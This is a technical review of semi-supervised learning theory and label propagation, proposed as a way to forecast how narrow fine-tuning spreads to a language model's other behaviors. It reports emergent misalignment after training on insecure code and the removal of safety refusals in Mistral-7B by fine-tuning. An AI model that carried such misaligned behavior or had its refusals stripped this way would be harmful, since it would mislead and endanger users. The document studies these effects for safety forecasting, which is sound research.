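Unlabeled data can also do harm. Ben-David and colleagues showed that common methods may mislead even in the favorable case where each of two classes forms a single-peaked distribution. For instance, two equal bell curves whose centers are less than two standard deviations apart add up to one hump that peaks exactly where the best boundary runs, so a method that looks for a boundary in a sparse region will put it somewhere else.

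The same method can help on one dataset and hurt on another. Von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, tested several methods on small datasets with 200 unlabeled points. On simple artificial data with ten labels, ordinary logistic regression, which ignored the unlabeled points, was 96.8% accurate. Label propagation, which passes labels along links between similar points, was 92.4% accurate, and a method that places class boundaries where data points are sparse was 86.5% accurate. But on a heart-disease dataset with 20 labels, this last method was 74.6% accurate, compared with 52.6% for logistic regression.

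### Do the inputs cause the labels?

One proposed way to predict which of these outcomes to expect is to ask whether inputs cause labels or labels cause inputs. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues started from the principle that how often a cause occurs carries no information about the mechanism by which it produces its effect. If inputs cause labels, the distribution of inputs, P(X), is therefore uninformative about how labels depend on inputs, P(Y|X), and unlabeled data should not help to estimate that dependence. If labels cause inputs, P(X) may be informative. For example, someone who writes a 7 chooses the digit before producing the image, so images of sevens tend to resemble one another. The prediction fitted results the researchers collected from three earlier studies, though they ran no new experiments. *From Statistical to Causal Learning*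 (2022) reports similar results in language processing.

Many problems have some inputs that cause the label and others that the label causes. A doctor diagnosing a disease, for example, looks at risk factors, which may cause it, and symptoms, which it causes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proposed the *conditional cluster assumption*, under which points share a label if they belong to the same cluster of effects, *given* their causes. In their example, the horizontal axis is a cause, the vertical axis is an effect, and each class follows its own line. On one line the effect is about half the cause, so (−4, −2) and (4, 2) have the same label although they are far apart. Methods that rely on plain distance group the points on the left together and the points on the right together, and mislabel almost half of them.

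This is a problem for the analogy with fine-tuning. A language model computes its answer from the prompt, so the prompt causes the behavior, and on a strict reading the distribution of prompts should be uninformative. But the analogy might still hold, because Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that the distribution of inputs can be informative when a hidden factor affects both inputs and labels. The writer's era is such a factor in pretraining text, since it affects the wording whatever the subject. Questions about birds and questions about inventions may therefore resemble the points (−4, −2) and (4, 2), in that they are far apart in subject but related to the writer's era in the same way. If so, a predictor that uses only the distance between prompts will miss the connection.

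### Expansion, or how well connected a class is

Under the cluster assumption, two points are either connected or not. In practice, a class may consist of two large groups joined by only a few points, and a label in one group may not spread to the other. *Expansion*, which Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022) used in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, measures how well connected a class is.

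Each input has a set of neighbors, such as other inputs within a small distance. (The paper also allows for deliberate alterations, such as cropping an image.) The neighborhood N(V) of a set V contains all neighbors of its members. Write P_i(V) for the share of class *i* that lies in V. The class satisfies (*a*, *c*)-expansion if every set V with P_i(V) ≤ *a* also satisfies

P_i(N(V)) ≥ min{*c* · P_i(V), 1}.

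In words, every small enough set either has a neighborhood at least *c* times its size or has the whole class as its neighborhood. If a class splits into two equal halves with no neighbors between them, each half is its own neighborhood, so *c* cannot exceed 1 for sets of that size. If 1% of the class is in the second half but neighbors the first, the first half's neighborhood is 51% of the class, so *c* can be at most 0.51/0.5, or 1.02.

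The main theorem is about *self-training*, in which a first model labels all the unlabeled data, mistakes included, and a second model learns from those labels. The second model also pays a penalty whenever it treats neighbors differently. The theorem requires that the first model mislabel less than a third of each class and that *c* exceed 3. (If the first model's worst error rate on any class is *ā*, the *c* in the bound is also capped at 1/*ā*.) Let μ be the share of inputs that lie so close to another class that even a perfect classifier would change its label under a small alteration. Then

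error of second model ≤ 2/(*c* − 1) × error of first model + 2*c*/(*c* − 1) × μ.

Suppose the first model mislabels 15% of every class. With *c* = 6 and μ = 0.01, the bound is 0.4 × 0.15 + 2.4 × 0.01, or 8.4%. With *c* = 4, it rises to 12.7%. As *c* approaches 3, the first term approaches the original 15%, and the guarantee of improvement disappears. Poor separation also removes the guarantee. With *c* = 6 and μ = 0.05, the bound is 18%, which is higher than the 15% error rate of the labels the second model started from.

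The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the second model copies a large set of the first model's mistakes. By expansion, that set has an even larger set of neighbors that the first model labeled correctly. To stay consistent, the second model would have to get those neighbors wrong too, so it would disagree with more of the first model's labels than if it had corrected the mistakes.

Expansion is a property of the full distribution and can be invisible in a sample. Wei and colleagues give an example with bell-shaped classes in many dimensions. In it, *c* is 1.5 for sets of up to half a class, but any two sampled points are almost certainly too far apart to be neighbors. Someone who plots a few thousand prompts by their activations could therefore see isolated points and wrongly conclude that nothing connects them.

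### Labels for inputs that nobody labeled

Wei's theorem needs a label on every input, and most of the labels have to be right. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) dropped the need to label every input in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Burns and colleagues found it in many experiments with language models in 2023.

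Lang and colleagues use movie reviews as an example. The teacher is a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if it occurs less often, and gives no label if the counts are equal. A student that represents reviews as bare lists of words can reproduce these labels perfectly by using only those two words, but then it has no basis for classifying the reviews the rule leaves unlabeled. A student that learns from the same labels but starts from the embeddings of a pretrained language model does much better on both labeled and unlabeled reviews, because of the difference in representation.

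The paper gives one theorem for how the student corrects wrong labels on covered inputs, meaning those the teacher labeled, and another for how it extends labels to uncovered inputs. Existing theory on learning from such rules had not addressed either effect.

For corrections, let α be the share of wrong labels in a class. The student's true error is at most its disagreement with the teacher plus α. Lang's first theorem replaces α in this limit with α(1 − 3*c*/2), where *c* now measures how well sets of correctly labeled inputs expand into the incorrectly labeled ones. It also adds a term for inputs where the student is not *robust*, meaning that it gives some neighbor a different label. With α = 0.1, *c* = 0.8, 10% disagreement and perfect robustness, the limit falls from 20% to 8%.

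The second theorem is easiest to follow when all the teacher's labels are right. Take the set U of uncovered inputs where the student is robust but wrong. Because it is robust there, it must also be wrong on every covered neighbor of U, and each of those is an error on the training labels. Suppose that for any such set above some small share *q* of the uncovered inputs, its neighbors make up more than *c* times that share of the covered ones. Then U cannot be larger than the training error divided by *c*, unless it is smaller than *q*. This gives

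error on uncovered inputs ≤ share where the student is not robust + max(*q*, training error/*c*).

If the training error is 5%, the student is not robust on 5% of uncovered inputs, and *q* is small, the bound is 15% for *c* = 0.5 and 55% for *c* = 0.1. The published theorem is more general and allows for wrong labels, provided uncovered inputs have suitable numbers of both correctly and incorrectly labeled neighbors.

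Lang's bound is the closest theorem to the problem of spread, which is to predict what a model does on the prompts its fine-tuning set doesn't cover. Those are nearly all possible prompts. Wei's bound, adapted to this setting, applies only if the labels cover at least two-thirds of all inputs. Lang's requires no minimum coverage, and the covered inputs need not be a random sample.

The theorem applies to fine-tuning if "correct" means "shows the behavior in the fine-tuning examples". Its upper limit on error then becomes a lower limit on spread. In the example with *c* = 0.5, the model would have to show the trained behavior on at least 85% of the uncovered prompts in the group. If *c* is tiny, the bound is useless, and the behavior may or may not spread. The theorem sets no upper limit on spread, so a developer could not use it to prove that a behavior would stay contained.

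Robustness at every neighbor is also a strong assumption for a language model, which may respond differently to two wordings of the same question. Lang and colleagues therefore proved versions for classifiers that give *most* neighbors of an input the same label as the input. If a random input and a random one of its neighbors get different labels 1% of the time, then at least 90% of inputs share a label with at least 90% of their neighbors. These versions also require that expansion not depend on a few weak links between neighbors.

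The team tested the theorems on the movie reviews, with paraphrases as neighbors. Among covered negative reviews, 11% had the wrong label and the measured expansion was 0.85. The theorem limited the student's error to 5%, and the student's highest error in five runs was 4%. Among covered positive reviews, 33% had the wrong label and expansion was only 0.50. The limit was 37%, so the theorem did not guarantee that the student would make fewer errors than the labels, and in the worst run the student made more (35%). On uncovered reviews, the limits were 37% for negative and 33% for positive, and the student's highest errors were 16% and 29%.

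The match is encouraging, but it covers only one task and one representation. The team could not search every set for the worst expansion, so it used the lowest value from repeated training runs, and the true value may be lower. A more important limit for forecasting is that the calculation uses the student's disagreement with the teacher, which is known only after training and would have to be estimated beforehand.

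### Examples that contain two patterns

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) built on this framework in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* to find out which training examples produce weak-to-strong generalization. They divide the patterns in the data into easy ones, which both the weak and the strong model can use, and hard ones, which only the strong model can use. The weak model reliably labels examples that contain an easy pattern. When such an example also contains a hard pattern, the strong model can learn the hard pattern from the label and then apply it to examples that contain only the hard pattern. The researchers call the share of examples with both kinds of pattern the *overlap density*.

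Nobody can observe the share of overlapping examples directly, so the team estimated it. They classed examples as hard-only if the weak model had low confidence on them. Among the rest, they classed examples as overlapping if their representations were most aligned with those of the hard-only examples. They then used a Qwen model with half a billion weights to label data for a Llama model with 8 billion, using 19 datasets, and varied the share of overlapping examples from 0 to 100%.

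The strong model generally improved more over the weak one as that share rose. With little overlap, the strong model could do worse than the weak one; with a moderate amount, it did about as well or slightly better; and with a lot, it came close to a strong model trained on true labels. The estimates were noisy, and where overlapping examples were scarce, a high share also meant a smaller training set, so the effects of share and size are hard to separate. In a cleaner test with artificial data, the gains appeared mainly on hard-only examples, as they should if the explanation is right.

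Something similar could happen in narrow fine-tuning. An answer that gives a novice insecure code without a warning is an example of both flawed Python and betraying someone's trust. A model that represents both features could learn the second from the same label and apply it to questions that don't involve code. This would also explain why 100 well-chosen harmless examples can damage a model's refusals more than 100 random ones. But Shin and colleagues measured accuracy at the intended task, so their curves don't measure spread to other behaviors.

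### Premises that narrow fine-tuning breaks

Standard theory assumes that labeled inputs are a random sample of all inputs, a condition that statisticians call "missing completely at random" (von Kügelgen et al.). Fine-tuning data doesn't meet this condition because people choose the prompts. All 6,000 prompts in the insecure-code set, for example, ask for code. Rigollet's majority rule makes no prediction for a cluster that contains no labeled points, so if questions about marriage form a separate cluster from requests for code, the rule gives no reason to expect the model's answers to them to change. Lang's theorem allows a biased choice of prompts, but it requires links from the uncovered prompts to the covered ones. So either the model's representation links the two groups in a way that a reader of the prompts would not notice, or the cluster assumption is the wrong explanation for this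 case.

The same answer can be insecure, unhelpful and deceptive at once, so behaviors don't divide into one fixed set of classes as digits do. Each description sorts prompts into different groups with different expansion, and no single set of classes could have predicted how far both the hash marks and the notation from the mathematics problems spread. A behavior may also appear in only some of a model's answers. If 20% of answers are misaligned, as on the selected questions in the insecure-code experiment, a theory that assigns each prompt its most likely label would classify the prompts as aligned and predict no spread. Versions for numerical outputs, such as those using the distance that Azizyan and colleagues defined, fit better because they can predict a probability.

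Wei's theorem also assumes that training penalizes a model for treating neighboring unlabeled inputs inconsistently. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty because its loss depends only on the training examples. Any consistency between neighbors therefore has to come from the network itself, and researchers would need to measure it in the starting model.

The most serious mismatch with semi-supervised learning may be that a model already has a behavior on every input before fine-tuning, while an unlabeled point has no label until one spreads to it. The model already answers questions about marriage, usually well, and some of its habits may be harder to change than others. For example, Mistral-7B kept refusing toxic requests after training had removed most of its refusals on other subjects.

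Taken literally, expansion could predict the opposite of spread. If existing behavior counts as a label on every prompt and the fine-tuning examples are a small group of exceptions, then Wei's counting argument favors the majority, and training should erase the exceptions. Fine-tuning on the exceptions alone avoids this because the old behavior is not in the loss. Mixing in ordinary chat puts some of the old behavior back into the loss, which may be why it kept misalignment negligible in five of six models trained on harmful advice. A usable forecast must therefore account for how strongly the old labels hold, as well as which prompts are neighbors.

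## Spreading labels over a graph of prompts

Label propagation, an algorithm from the early 2000s, gives a rule for weighing the influence of neighboring prompts against that of the old behavior. It links similar points into a graph, fixes the values of the labeled points, and spreads those values along the links until the values of the unlabeled points stop changing.

### The algorithm

Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2006), in *Label Propagation and Quadratic Criterion*, compare several versions. With labels of 1 and 0, the basic one works as follows:

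1. Represent every point, labeled or not, as a vector.
2. Link points that are close together. One common rule links two points if either is among the other's *k* nearest neighbors.
3. Give each link a weight. A common choice for two points at distance *d* is *w* = e^(−*d*²/2σ²), where σ is the link width. The weight is near 1 if *d* is much smaller than σ and near 0 if it is much larger.
4. Set the labeled points to their labels and all other points to 0.
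5. Replace the value of each unlabeled point with the weighted average of its neighbors' values, keep the labeled points as they are, and repeat until nothing changes.

Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* (2003), showed which values this process settles on. They defined the energy of a set of values *f* as

E(*f*) = ½ Σ_ij w_ij (f_i − f_j)²,

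which is large when strongly linked points have different values. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each unlabeled value is zero, so Σ_j w_ij (f_i − f_j) = 0. Rearranging gives

f_i = Σ_j w_ij f_j / Σ_j w_ij.

Each unlabeled value is thus the weighted average of its neighbors' values, which is exactly the condition under which step 5 stops changing anything. Mathematicians call such a function harmonic. If every unlabeled point has some path to a labeled one, there is only one solution, and a computer can find it without repeated averaging. Let *W* be the matrix of link weights and *D* the diagonal matrix of each point's total link weight, and let the subscripts U and L pick out unlabeled and labeled points. Then

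f_U = (D_UU − W_UU)⁻¹ W_UL f_L.

The same solution describes a random walk. A walker starts at an unlabeled point and follows links at random, with heavier links more likely, until it reaches a labeled point. The value f_i is the probability that this labeled point has label 1. A point can therefore get a high value through a chain of intermediate points even if it lies far from every label. This lets the algorithm label a crescent-shaped cluster correctly when copying the nearest label would get one end wrong.

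### Prompts as points

In the fine-tuning case, each point is a prompt, located by its activation in the starting model at a chosen layer and token. The fine-tuning prompts are fixed at 1, which stands for the trained behavior, while 0 stands for the old behavior. The value of any other prompt is the forecast of how far its answers will move toward the trained behavior.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and the effect of a small training step on other prompts depends on the model's gradients, through the tangent kernel. This process does not average anything over a graph, so using label spreading to predict its effects rests on the hypothesis that behavior after training will vary smoothly across the starting model's activations. In *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Balcan and Blum set out when an assumption of this type is useful. The true rule has to satisfy it,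 at least approximately, and the data have to be arranged so that it excludes many other rules. For example, an assumption about clusters would exclude no rules if the activations of all prompts formed one even cloud.

Fixing the values of only the fine-tuning prompts makes the forecast useless, because every prompt connected to them then gets the value 1. If some connected prompts had values below 1, one of them would have the lowest value. That value is the average of its neighbors' values, and none of those is lower, so all its neighbors must have the same value. The same applies to their neighbors, and so on until the chain reaches a fine-tuning prompt, whose value is 1, which contradicts the assumption. The random walk gives the same result, because it can end only at fine-tuning prompts. The algorithm would therefore predict complete spread whether the model was fine-tuned on insecure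 code, poems or old bird names.

So the graph also needs zeros. Ordinary chat mixed into the training data supplies some of them. For all other prompts, one can add a penalty for leaving the old behavior:

E(*f*) = ½ Σ_ij w_ij (f_i − f_j)² + Σ_i λ_i f_i².

The second sum runs over the prompts without fixed values, and λ_i measures how strongly the old behavior is anchored on prompt *i*. The solution becomes

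f_i = Σ_j w_ij f_j / (Σ_j w_ij + λ_i).

Linking each prompt, with weight λ_i, to its own reference point with a fixed value of 0 gives the same result. Zhu and colleagues used the same technique, calling the added points "dongle" nodes, to combine label propagation with another classifier's predictions. Bengio and colleagues include a small, equal penalty on every point to keep the calculation stable.

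### A worked example

Suppose the fine-tuning set contains prompt A, a request for a function that copies a file. Three untrained prompts are requests for a login page (u1), advice on securing an office network (u2) and something to do on a dull afternoon (u3). Reference prompt F is a request for a bread recipe, and the old behavior is certain to persist there. A's value is fixed at 1 and F's at 0. The link weights, invented for the example, are 0.8 for A–u1, 0.6 for u1–u2, 0.2 for u2–F, 0.1 for u2–u3 and 0.9 for u3–F.

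Each unlabeled value has to be the average of its neighbors' values:

u1 = (0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × u2) / 1.4

u2 = (0.6 × u1 + 0.1 × u3 + 0.2 × 0) / 0.9

u3 = (0.1 × u2 + 0.9 × 0) / 1.0

The third equation gives u3 = 0.1 × u2. Substituting this into the second gives u2 = 0.674 × u1. The first then gives u1 = 0.80, so u2 = 0.54 and u3 = 0.05. The table compares this solution with those for three altered graphs.

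| Change to the graph | u1 | u2 | u3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Weight of u1–u2 cut from 0.6 to 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Links to F ten times weaker | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Links to F ten times stronger | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

In the original graph, the forecast for u2 is 0.54, more than halfway to the trained behavior, although u2 is connected to A only through u1. The link between u1 and u2 joins a cluster around A to a cluster around F. Weakening this link lowers the forecast for u2 to 0.23. It also raises the forecast for u1 from 0.80 to 0.91, because less of the old behavior reaches u1 from the cluster around F. When the links between clusters are weak, the forecast is therefore for strong effects near the training data and little change beyond.

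F has a fixed value of 0, so its links act as anchors, with λ equal to 0.2 for u2 and 0.9 for u3. The last two rows of the table show that if these anchors are misjudged by a factor of ten, the order of the three prompts stays the same, but the forecast for u2 ranges from 0.14 to 0.84. Without accurate anchors, a graph like this may still be able to rank prompts from most to least exposed, but it cannot forecast how often misaligned answers will appear.

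Zhu and colleagues had a similar problem in ordinary classification, where the raw values often assigned far too many points to one class. They rescaled the values so that the classes had the right proportions, which they took from prior knowledge or estimated from the labels. That method can't be used here because the labels in a fine-tuning set are all 1, and the proportion of changed answers is one of the things to predict.

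### What anchoring can explain

Anchors can make spread stronger in one direction than in the other, which distance alone cannot do. In Mistral-7B, training on safety requests removed 85% of the model's cybersecurity refusals, while training on cybersecurity requests removed only 32% of its safety refusals. If a single link of weight 1 joins the two subjects and the trained subject has the value 1, the other has the value 1/(1 + λ), where λ is its anchor. Anchors of 0.2 for cybersecurity and 2 for safety would give values of 0.83 and 0.33, close to the observed 85% and 32%.

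Two adjustable numbers can fit almost any two results, so this fit is no evidence by itself. But safety refusals were also harder to remove directly. Training on safety requests removed 61% of safety refusals, while training on cybersecurity requests removed 91% of cybersecurity refusals. A stronger anchor for safety refusals could explain this difference, but so could the greater variety of the safety requests.

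Different features of the same training data could also have anchors of different strengths. If the old way of ending an answer had a weak anchor and the old way of writing the answer had a strong one, a single graph could predict that the hash marks from the mathematics problems spread further than the notation.

This counts as prediction only if the anchors are measured before training. One possible measure is the probability that the starting model gives its usual type of answer to a prompt. A refusal with a probability of 99.9% may survive a change that removes one with a probability of 70%. Nobody seems to have tested whether this or any other measure gives the right values of λ.

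A graph of prompts also leaves out the answers. Bengio and colleagues point out that the matrix used to spread the labels does not depend on the labels. Two datasets with the same prompts but different answers therefore produce the same numbers, and only the meaning of the label "1" changes. A graph of Anthropic's ethical dilemmas alone could not have predicted how much more training on them helped after the answers were rewritten to fit Claude's constitution. Adding each prompt to the graph together with its answer might help, but the prompts being forecast have no trained answers yet.

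### A normalized version, and prompts outside the graph

In the basic algorithm, a point with many heavy links has a large influence on its surroundings. Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues, in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency* (2003), reduced this effect by dividing each link weight by √(d_i d_j), where d_i and d_j are the total link weights of the two points. Let *S* be the matrix of these normalized weights and *Y* the matrix of starting labels, with one column per class and zeros for unlabeled points. Each round of their algorithm computes

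F(t + 1) = αSF(t) + (1 − α)Y,

where α is between 0 and 1. Every point thus takes a share α of its new value from its neighbors and the rest from its starting label. The values converge to

F* = (1 − α)(I − αS)⁻¹Y,

where *I* is the identity matrix. Each unlabeled point then gets the class with the largest value.

The constant α controls how far labels spread, because a label's contribution includes a factor of α^*k* after crossing *k* links. After ten links, that factor is 0.90 for α = 0.99, the value used in Zhou's experiments, and about 0.001 for α = 0.5.

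The limit also minimizes the sum of two penalties, one on differences between linked points and one on departures from the starting values. Because unlabeled points start at zero, the second penalty pulls them toward zero, as Bengio and colleagues note. In Zhou's method, a value near zero means only that a point has little evidence for any class. If a forecaster instead uses a single column in which 0 means "old behavior", the second penalty pulls every unlabeled prompt toward its old behavior with equal strength. This is a simple default, but it cannot represent one refusal being harder to remove than another.

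Both methods give values only to points in the graph, but a developer will also want forecasts for prompts that users have not yet written. Bengio and colleagues show that a new point's value can be the average of the values already computed, weighted by the strength of its links to those points. If a new prompt in the worked example is linked only to u1 and u3, with equal strength, its forecast is halfway between 0.80 and 0.05, or about 0.43.

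In *Manifold Regularization*, Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani (2006) instead learn a function defined for every possible input. They choose the function that minimizes the sum of three terms: the error on labeled points, a penalty for varying too sharply across the whole input space, and the graph penalty for differences between linked points. Its value at a new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to all the points in the graph, labeled and unlabeled. They keep the second term because the graph is built from a limited sample and because the manifold assumption may fail. A forecaster could also use the second term to rely less on the graph where the sample of prompts is thin.

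### How the choice of links changes the forecast

The link width σ can change a forecast a great deal. If one neighbor is at distance 1 and another is at distance 2, the link to the closer one is 1.5 times as heavy when σ = 2 and about 400 times as heavy when σ = 0.5. Zhu and colleagues show that as σ approaches zero, the algorithm reduces to repeatedly finding the unlabeled point closest to any labeled one and copying that label to it. This works only if the classes are extremely well separated, since one wrong step across a gap will mislabel everything on the other side. A very large σ gives all links about the same weight, so every unlabeled point gets the plain average of the fixed labels.

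The number of neighbors involves a similar choice. With too few, the graph can break into pieces, and a piece without a fixed point has no unique solution. Adding a small anchor everywhere makes the solution unique but gives the whole piece the value 0, so the forecast is "no change" for prompts that are merely not connected to any fixed point. Too many neighbors create links across the gaps between clusters, like the bridge in the worked example.

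High dimensions make both problems worse. Bengio and colleagues consider points spread evenly through a cube. In two dimensions, a smaller cube that holds 1% of the points has sides one-tenth as long as the full cube's. In 50 dimensions, its sides have to be 91% as long, so a point's "neighbors" are spread across most of the cube's width. The difficulty depends on the dimension of the surface near which the data lie, which can be much lower than 5,120, the number of values in each of Qwen2.5-14B's activations. A graph may work well if prompts vary in only a few independent ways, but it may need far more prompts than anyone can collect if they vary in dozens or if the surface curves sharply.

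Plain similarity may also reflect the wrong features. In *Efficient and Context-Aware Label Propagation*, Li, Su and colleagues (2024) ran label propagation on the representations of a model that handles both images and text. Those representations include a picture's background and style, which are irrelevant to identifying the type of car it shows. They therefore gave more weight to the dimensions that best separated the text descriptions of the classes. In a graph of prompts, the programming language or length of a request might similarly hide what insecure code has in common with bad advice about marriage. But reweighting requires knowing which features matter, and we often don't know that when forecasting how fine-tuning will spread.

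Another adjustment weakens links that cross sparse regions, in keeping with the cluster assumption. *Probability-Density-Aware Semi-supervised Learning* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) estimates the density of the data at several places along the straight line between two points and reduces the link's weight if the density is low. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, this raised accuracy from 62.3% to 65.9% with 400 labels, but by only 0.6 points with 2,500 labels. Like cutting the link between u1 and u2, this adjustment could turn a forecast of spread into one of containment.

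There is no obviously right way to choose these settings. Zhou and colleagues knew of no reliable method when labels are very few, so they gave each algorithm they compared its best settings, apart from fixing α. A forecaster can't do that, because finding the best settings requires knowing the results. Zhu and colleagues proposed choosing the widths that bring the unlabeled values closest to 0 or 1. That criterion suits digits, which each have one correct label, but it would work badly for predicting how behaviors spread. After training on insecure code, only 6% of GPT-4o's answers to the preregistered questions were misaligned, and the criterion would favor graphs that miss such intermediate rates.

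### Few labels among endless unlabeled points

Adding unlabeled points to the graph can make the algorithm worse. Nadler, Srebro and Zhou proved in *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian* (2009) that this happens in two or more dimensions when the number of labels is fixed. As the number of unlabeled points grows without limit, the solution approaches the same constant value everywhere except for a narrow spike at each labeled point.

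This happens because narrow spikes add almost no energy. If the value changes from a label to the constant background within a radius *r*, the slope is about 1/*r*. The energy depends on the squared slope, 1/*r*², times the volume of the spike, which is proportional to *r*^*d* in *d* dimensions, so the energy is proportional to *r*^(*d* − 2). In three dimensions, halving the radius halves the energy, so the lowest-energy solution has infinitely thin spikes and a flat background. (Two dimensions require a spike of a different shape.) Neither allowing some error on the labels nor keeping the link width fixed solves the problem. In terms of the random walk, the walker takes so long to find one of the few labels that its starting point no longer matters.

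In one of Nadler's examples, 3,000 points came from two bell-shaped classes, with two labeled points in each. The computed values were almost the same everywhere, and separating the classes at zero, halfway between their labels of −1 and 1, mislabeled 45% of the points. Solving the same equations by repeated averaging, but stopping after 1,000 rounds, before the values had converged, gave an error of 17%.

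If the solution were flat, the forecast of spread would depend on which reference prompts the forecaster chose. Calder, Cook and colleagues (2020) show in *Poisson Learning* that the background value is the average of the fixed labels, weighted by how heavily each labeled point is linked. With 6,000 fine-tuning prompts labeled 1 and 2,000 equally well-linked reference prompts labeled 0, almost every other prompt would get a value near 0.75, whatever it was about. With 6,000 reference prompts, the value would be near 0.5. Anchoring every prompt does not solve the problem. If each step of the walk has the same small chance of ending at the old behavior, then as the graph grows, nearly all walks end there before reaching a trained prompt, and the forecast approaches zero.

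The flat solution still contains useful information. Calder and colleagues tested the basic algorithm on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It was about 95% accurate with 16 labels per digit but only 16% accurate with one, barely better than guessing among ten digits. When they subtracted the background value before choosing a label, the one-label accuracy rose to 85.9%, so the small differences around each spike were enough to identify most of the digits. This is another reason to trust the ranking of prompts more than the values when predicting spread.

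The team's own method, Poisson learning, builds this correction into the equations. It treats each labeled point as a source whose strength is its label minus the average label, then solves for the values across the graph that balance these sources. It too needs reference prompts, because with fine-tuning prompts alone every label is 1, so each label minus the average is 0 and the solution is zero everywhere.

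Other repairs restore the energy penalty on spikes. One replaces the squared differences in the energy with a higher power *p*. A spike's energy is then proportional to *r*^(*d* − *p*), which no longer shrinks with the radius *r* once *p* exceeds the dimension *d*. The calculation is slower, and for activations that vary in dozens of ways, *p* would have to be very large. A second repair strengthens the links around labeled points, though an early version still failed when labels were very scarce. Nadler and colleagues discuss a third, which allows only combinations of the few smoothest patterns on the graph. It avoids the flat limit but works well only if the behavior roughly follows those patterns.

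Calder, Slepčev and Thorpe (2020), in *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates*, worked out how many labels the basic algorithm needs. Let β be the share of points with labels and ε the length of the links, on a scale where the data are about one unit across. The solution flattens if β is far below ε² and behaves well if β is far above it. If links reach a tenth of the way across the data, for example, labels should make up well over 1% of the points. One version of the theorem allows all the labels to lie in one part of the space if they are dense enough there, and fine-tuning prompts are similarly concentrated. A forecaster who put 6,000 of them in a graph with 10,000 other prompts might therefore avoid a flat solution, but adding millions of ordinary prompts could bring the problem back.

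### Uses with language models so far

No published study appears to run label propagation over a language model's prompts to predict how fine-tuning will change its behavior. Several studies combine label propagation with language models for other purposes.

Sharma, Agarwal and Kumar (2026), in *G-Loss*, use the algorithm as part of the training loss for models that classify documents. For each batch of documents, they build a graph from the model's current representations, hide some of the labels, and let the algorithm fill them in from the rest. The loss increases when the filled-in labels are wrong. With a tuned link width, this raised the accuracy of BERT, a small language model from 2018, from 85.6% to 86.6% on movie reviews. With a width calculated from a formula, accuracy was 86.2% on the reviews and fell from 71.1% to 70.6% on medical abstracts. They rebuild the graph after every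 update because training changes the representations. A forecast has to use the starting model's graph, which may be out of date by the end of fine-tuning.

Other studies use the algorithm, or something like it, to assign labels. Li and colleagues treat text descriptions as labeled points and images as unlabeled ones, so that a model can classify the images without further training. *Actions Speak Louder than Prompts* (2025) tests how well language models classify points in existing graphs, with ten rounds of label propagation as a simple baseline. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) is closer to what a forecast would require, since it reads labels from a pretrained model's activations. But it does so with linear classifiers, and it uses the labels as data for fine-tuning, not to predict the side effects of that fine-tuning.

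These studies measure whether points get the right labels, so they provide little evidence about whether behavior spreads along the same links. Researchers could test this directly on an open model by recording its activations on the training and evaluation prompts, choosing the layer, link width and anchors using earlier fine-tunes, and publishing the forecast before training begins. The graph would be justified only if the forecast ranked prompts better than their plain distance from the training data does. Prompts like u2, which lie far from the training data but have a chain of close neighbors leading back to it, matter most for this comparison.

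## Overlap between gradients and the side effects it forces

Label propagation assumes that behavior varies smoothly across a model's activations. One can instead use the starting model's gradients to calculate how a small training step on one input changes the output on any other.

### How one training step changes another output

Suppose for now that a model's output on an input *x* is a single number, f(x), and let ∇f(x) be the gradient of that output, as opposed to the gradient of the loss. With half the squared error as the loss, a training step on an input *x′* with target *y′* changes the weights θ by

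Δθ = η (y′ − f(x′)) ∇f(x′),

where η is the step size. To find the effect on another input *x*, multiply each weight's change by the sensitivity of f(x) to that weight, then add up the results. For a small step, this gives

Δf(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · Δθ = η (y′ − f(x′)) [∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)].

The dot product in brackets is the *tangent kernel*, k(x, x′). If it is positive, the step moves the outputs on *x* and *x′* in the same direction. If it is negative, they move in opposite directions, and if it is zero, the output on *x* does not change. In the earlier toy model, where each gradient equals the input, the kernel with the training input (1, 2) is 3 for (3, 0) and 0 for (2, −1).

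A language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary, so the kernel between two inputs is a large table with an entry for each pair of outputs. In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduce this table to one number by summing the model's outputs before taking the gradient. In their tests, gradients of different outputs had a similarity below 0.02, so summing the outputs loses little.

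For one layer and one token, the gradient combines the activation *a* that enters the layer with a backward signal *b*, which measures how sensitive the output is to what the layer produces. The layer contributes (a · a′)(b · b′) to the kernel, where a′ and b′ are the same quantities for a second prompt. If two prompts have activations with a similarity of 0.9 but backward signals with a similarity of −0.5, the layer contributes −0.45 (for vectors of length 1), and training it on one prompt pushes the other's output the opposite way. Comparing only activations would miss this effect because it leaves out the backward signals.

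### Small updates as kernel regression

If the gradients barely change during training, the total change in the weights is a weighted sum of the training examples' gradients. The change in the output on *x* is then a weighted sum of the kernel values between *x* and the training inputs. Training that fits every example fixes the weights in this sum, which gives

Δf(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ r.

Here *k*(*x*) is the vector of kernel values between *x* and each training input, *K* is the matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, and *r* is the vector of changes that the examples require. This is kernel regression. Adding a constant σ to the diagonal of *K* gives a version for training that stops early or penalizes large changes. The formula uses only the starting model and the training data, including the answers, which enter through *r*, so one can evaluate it before training.

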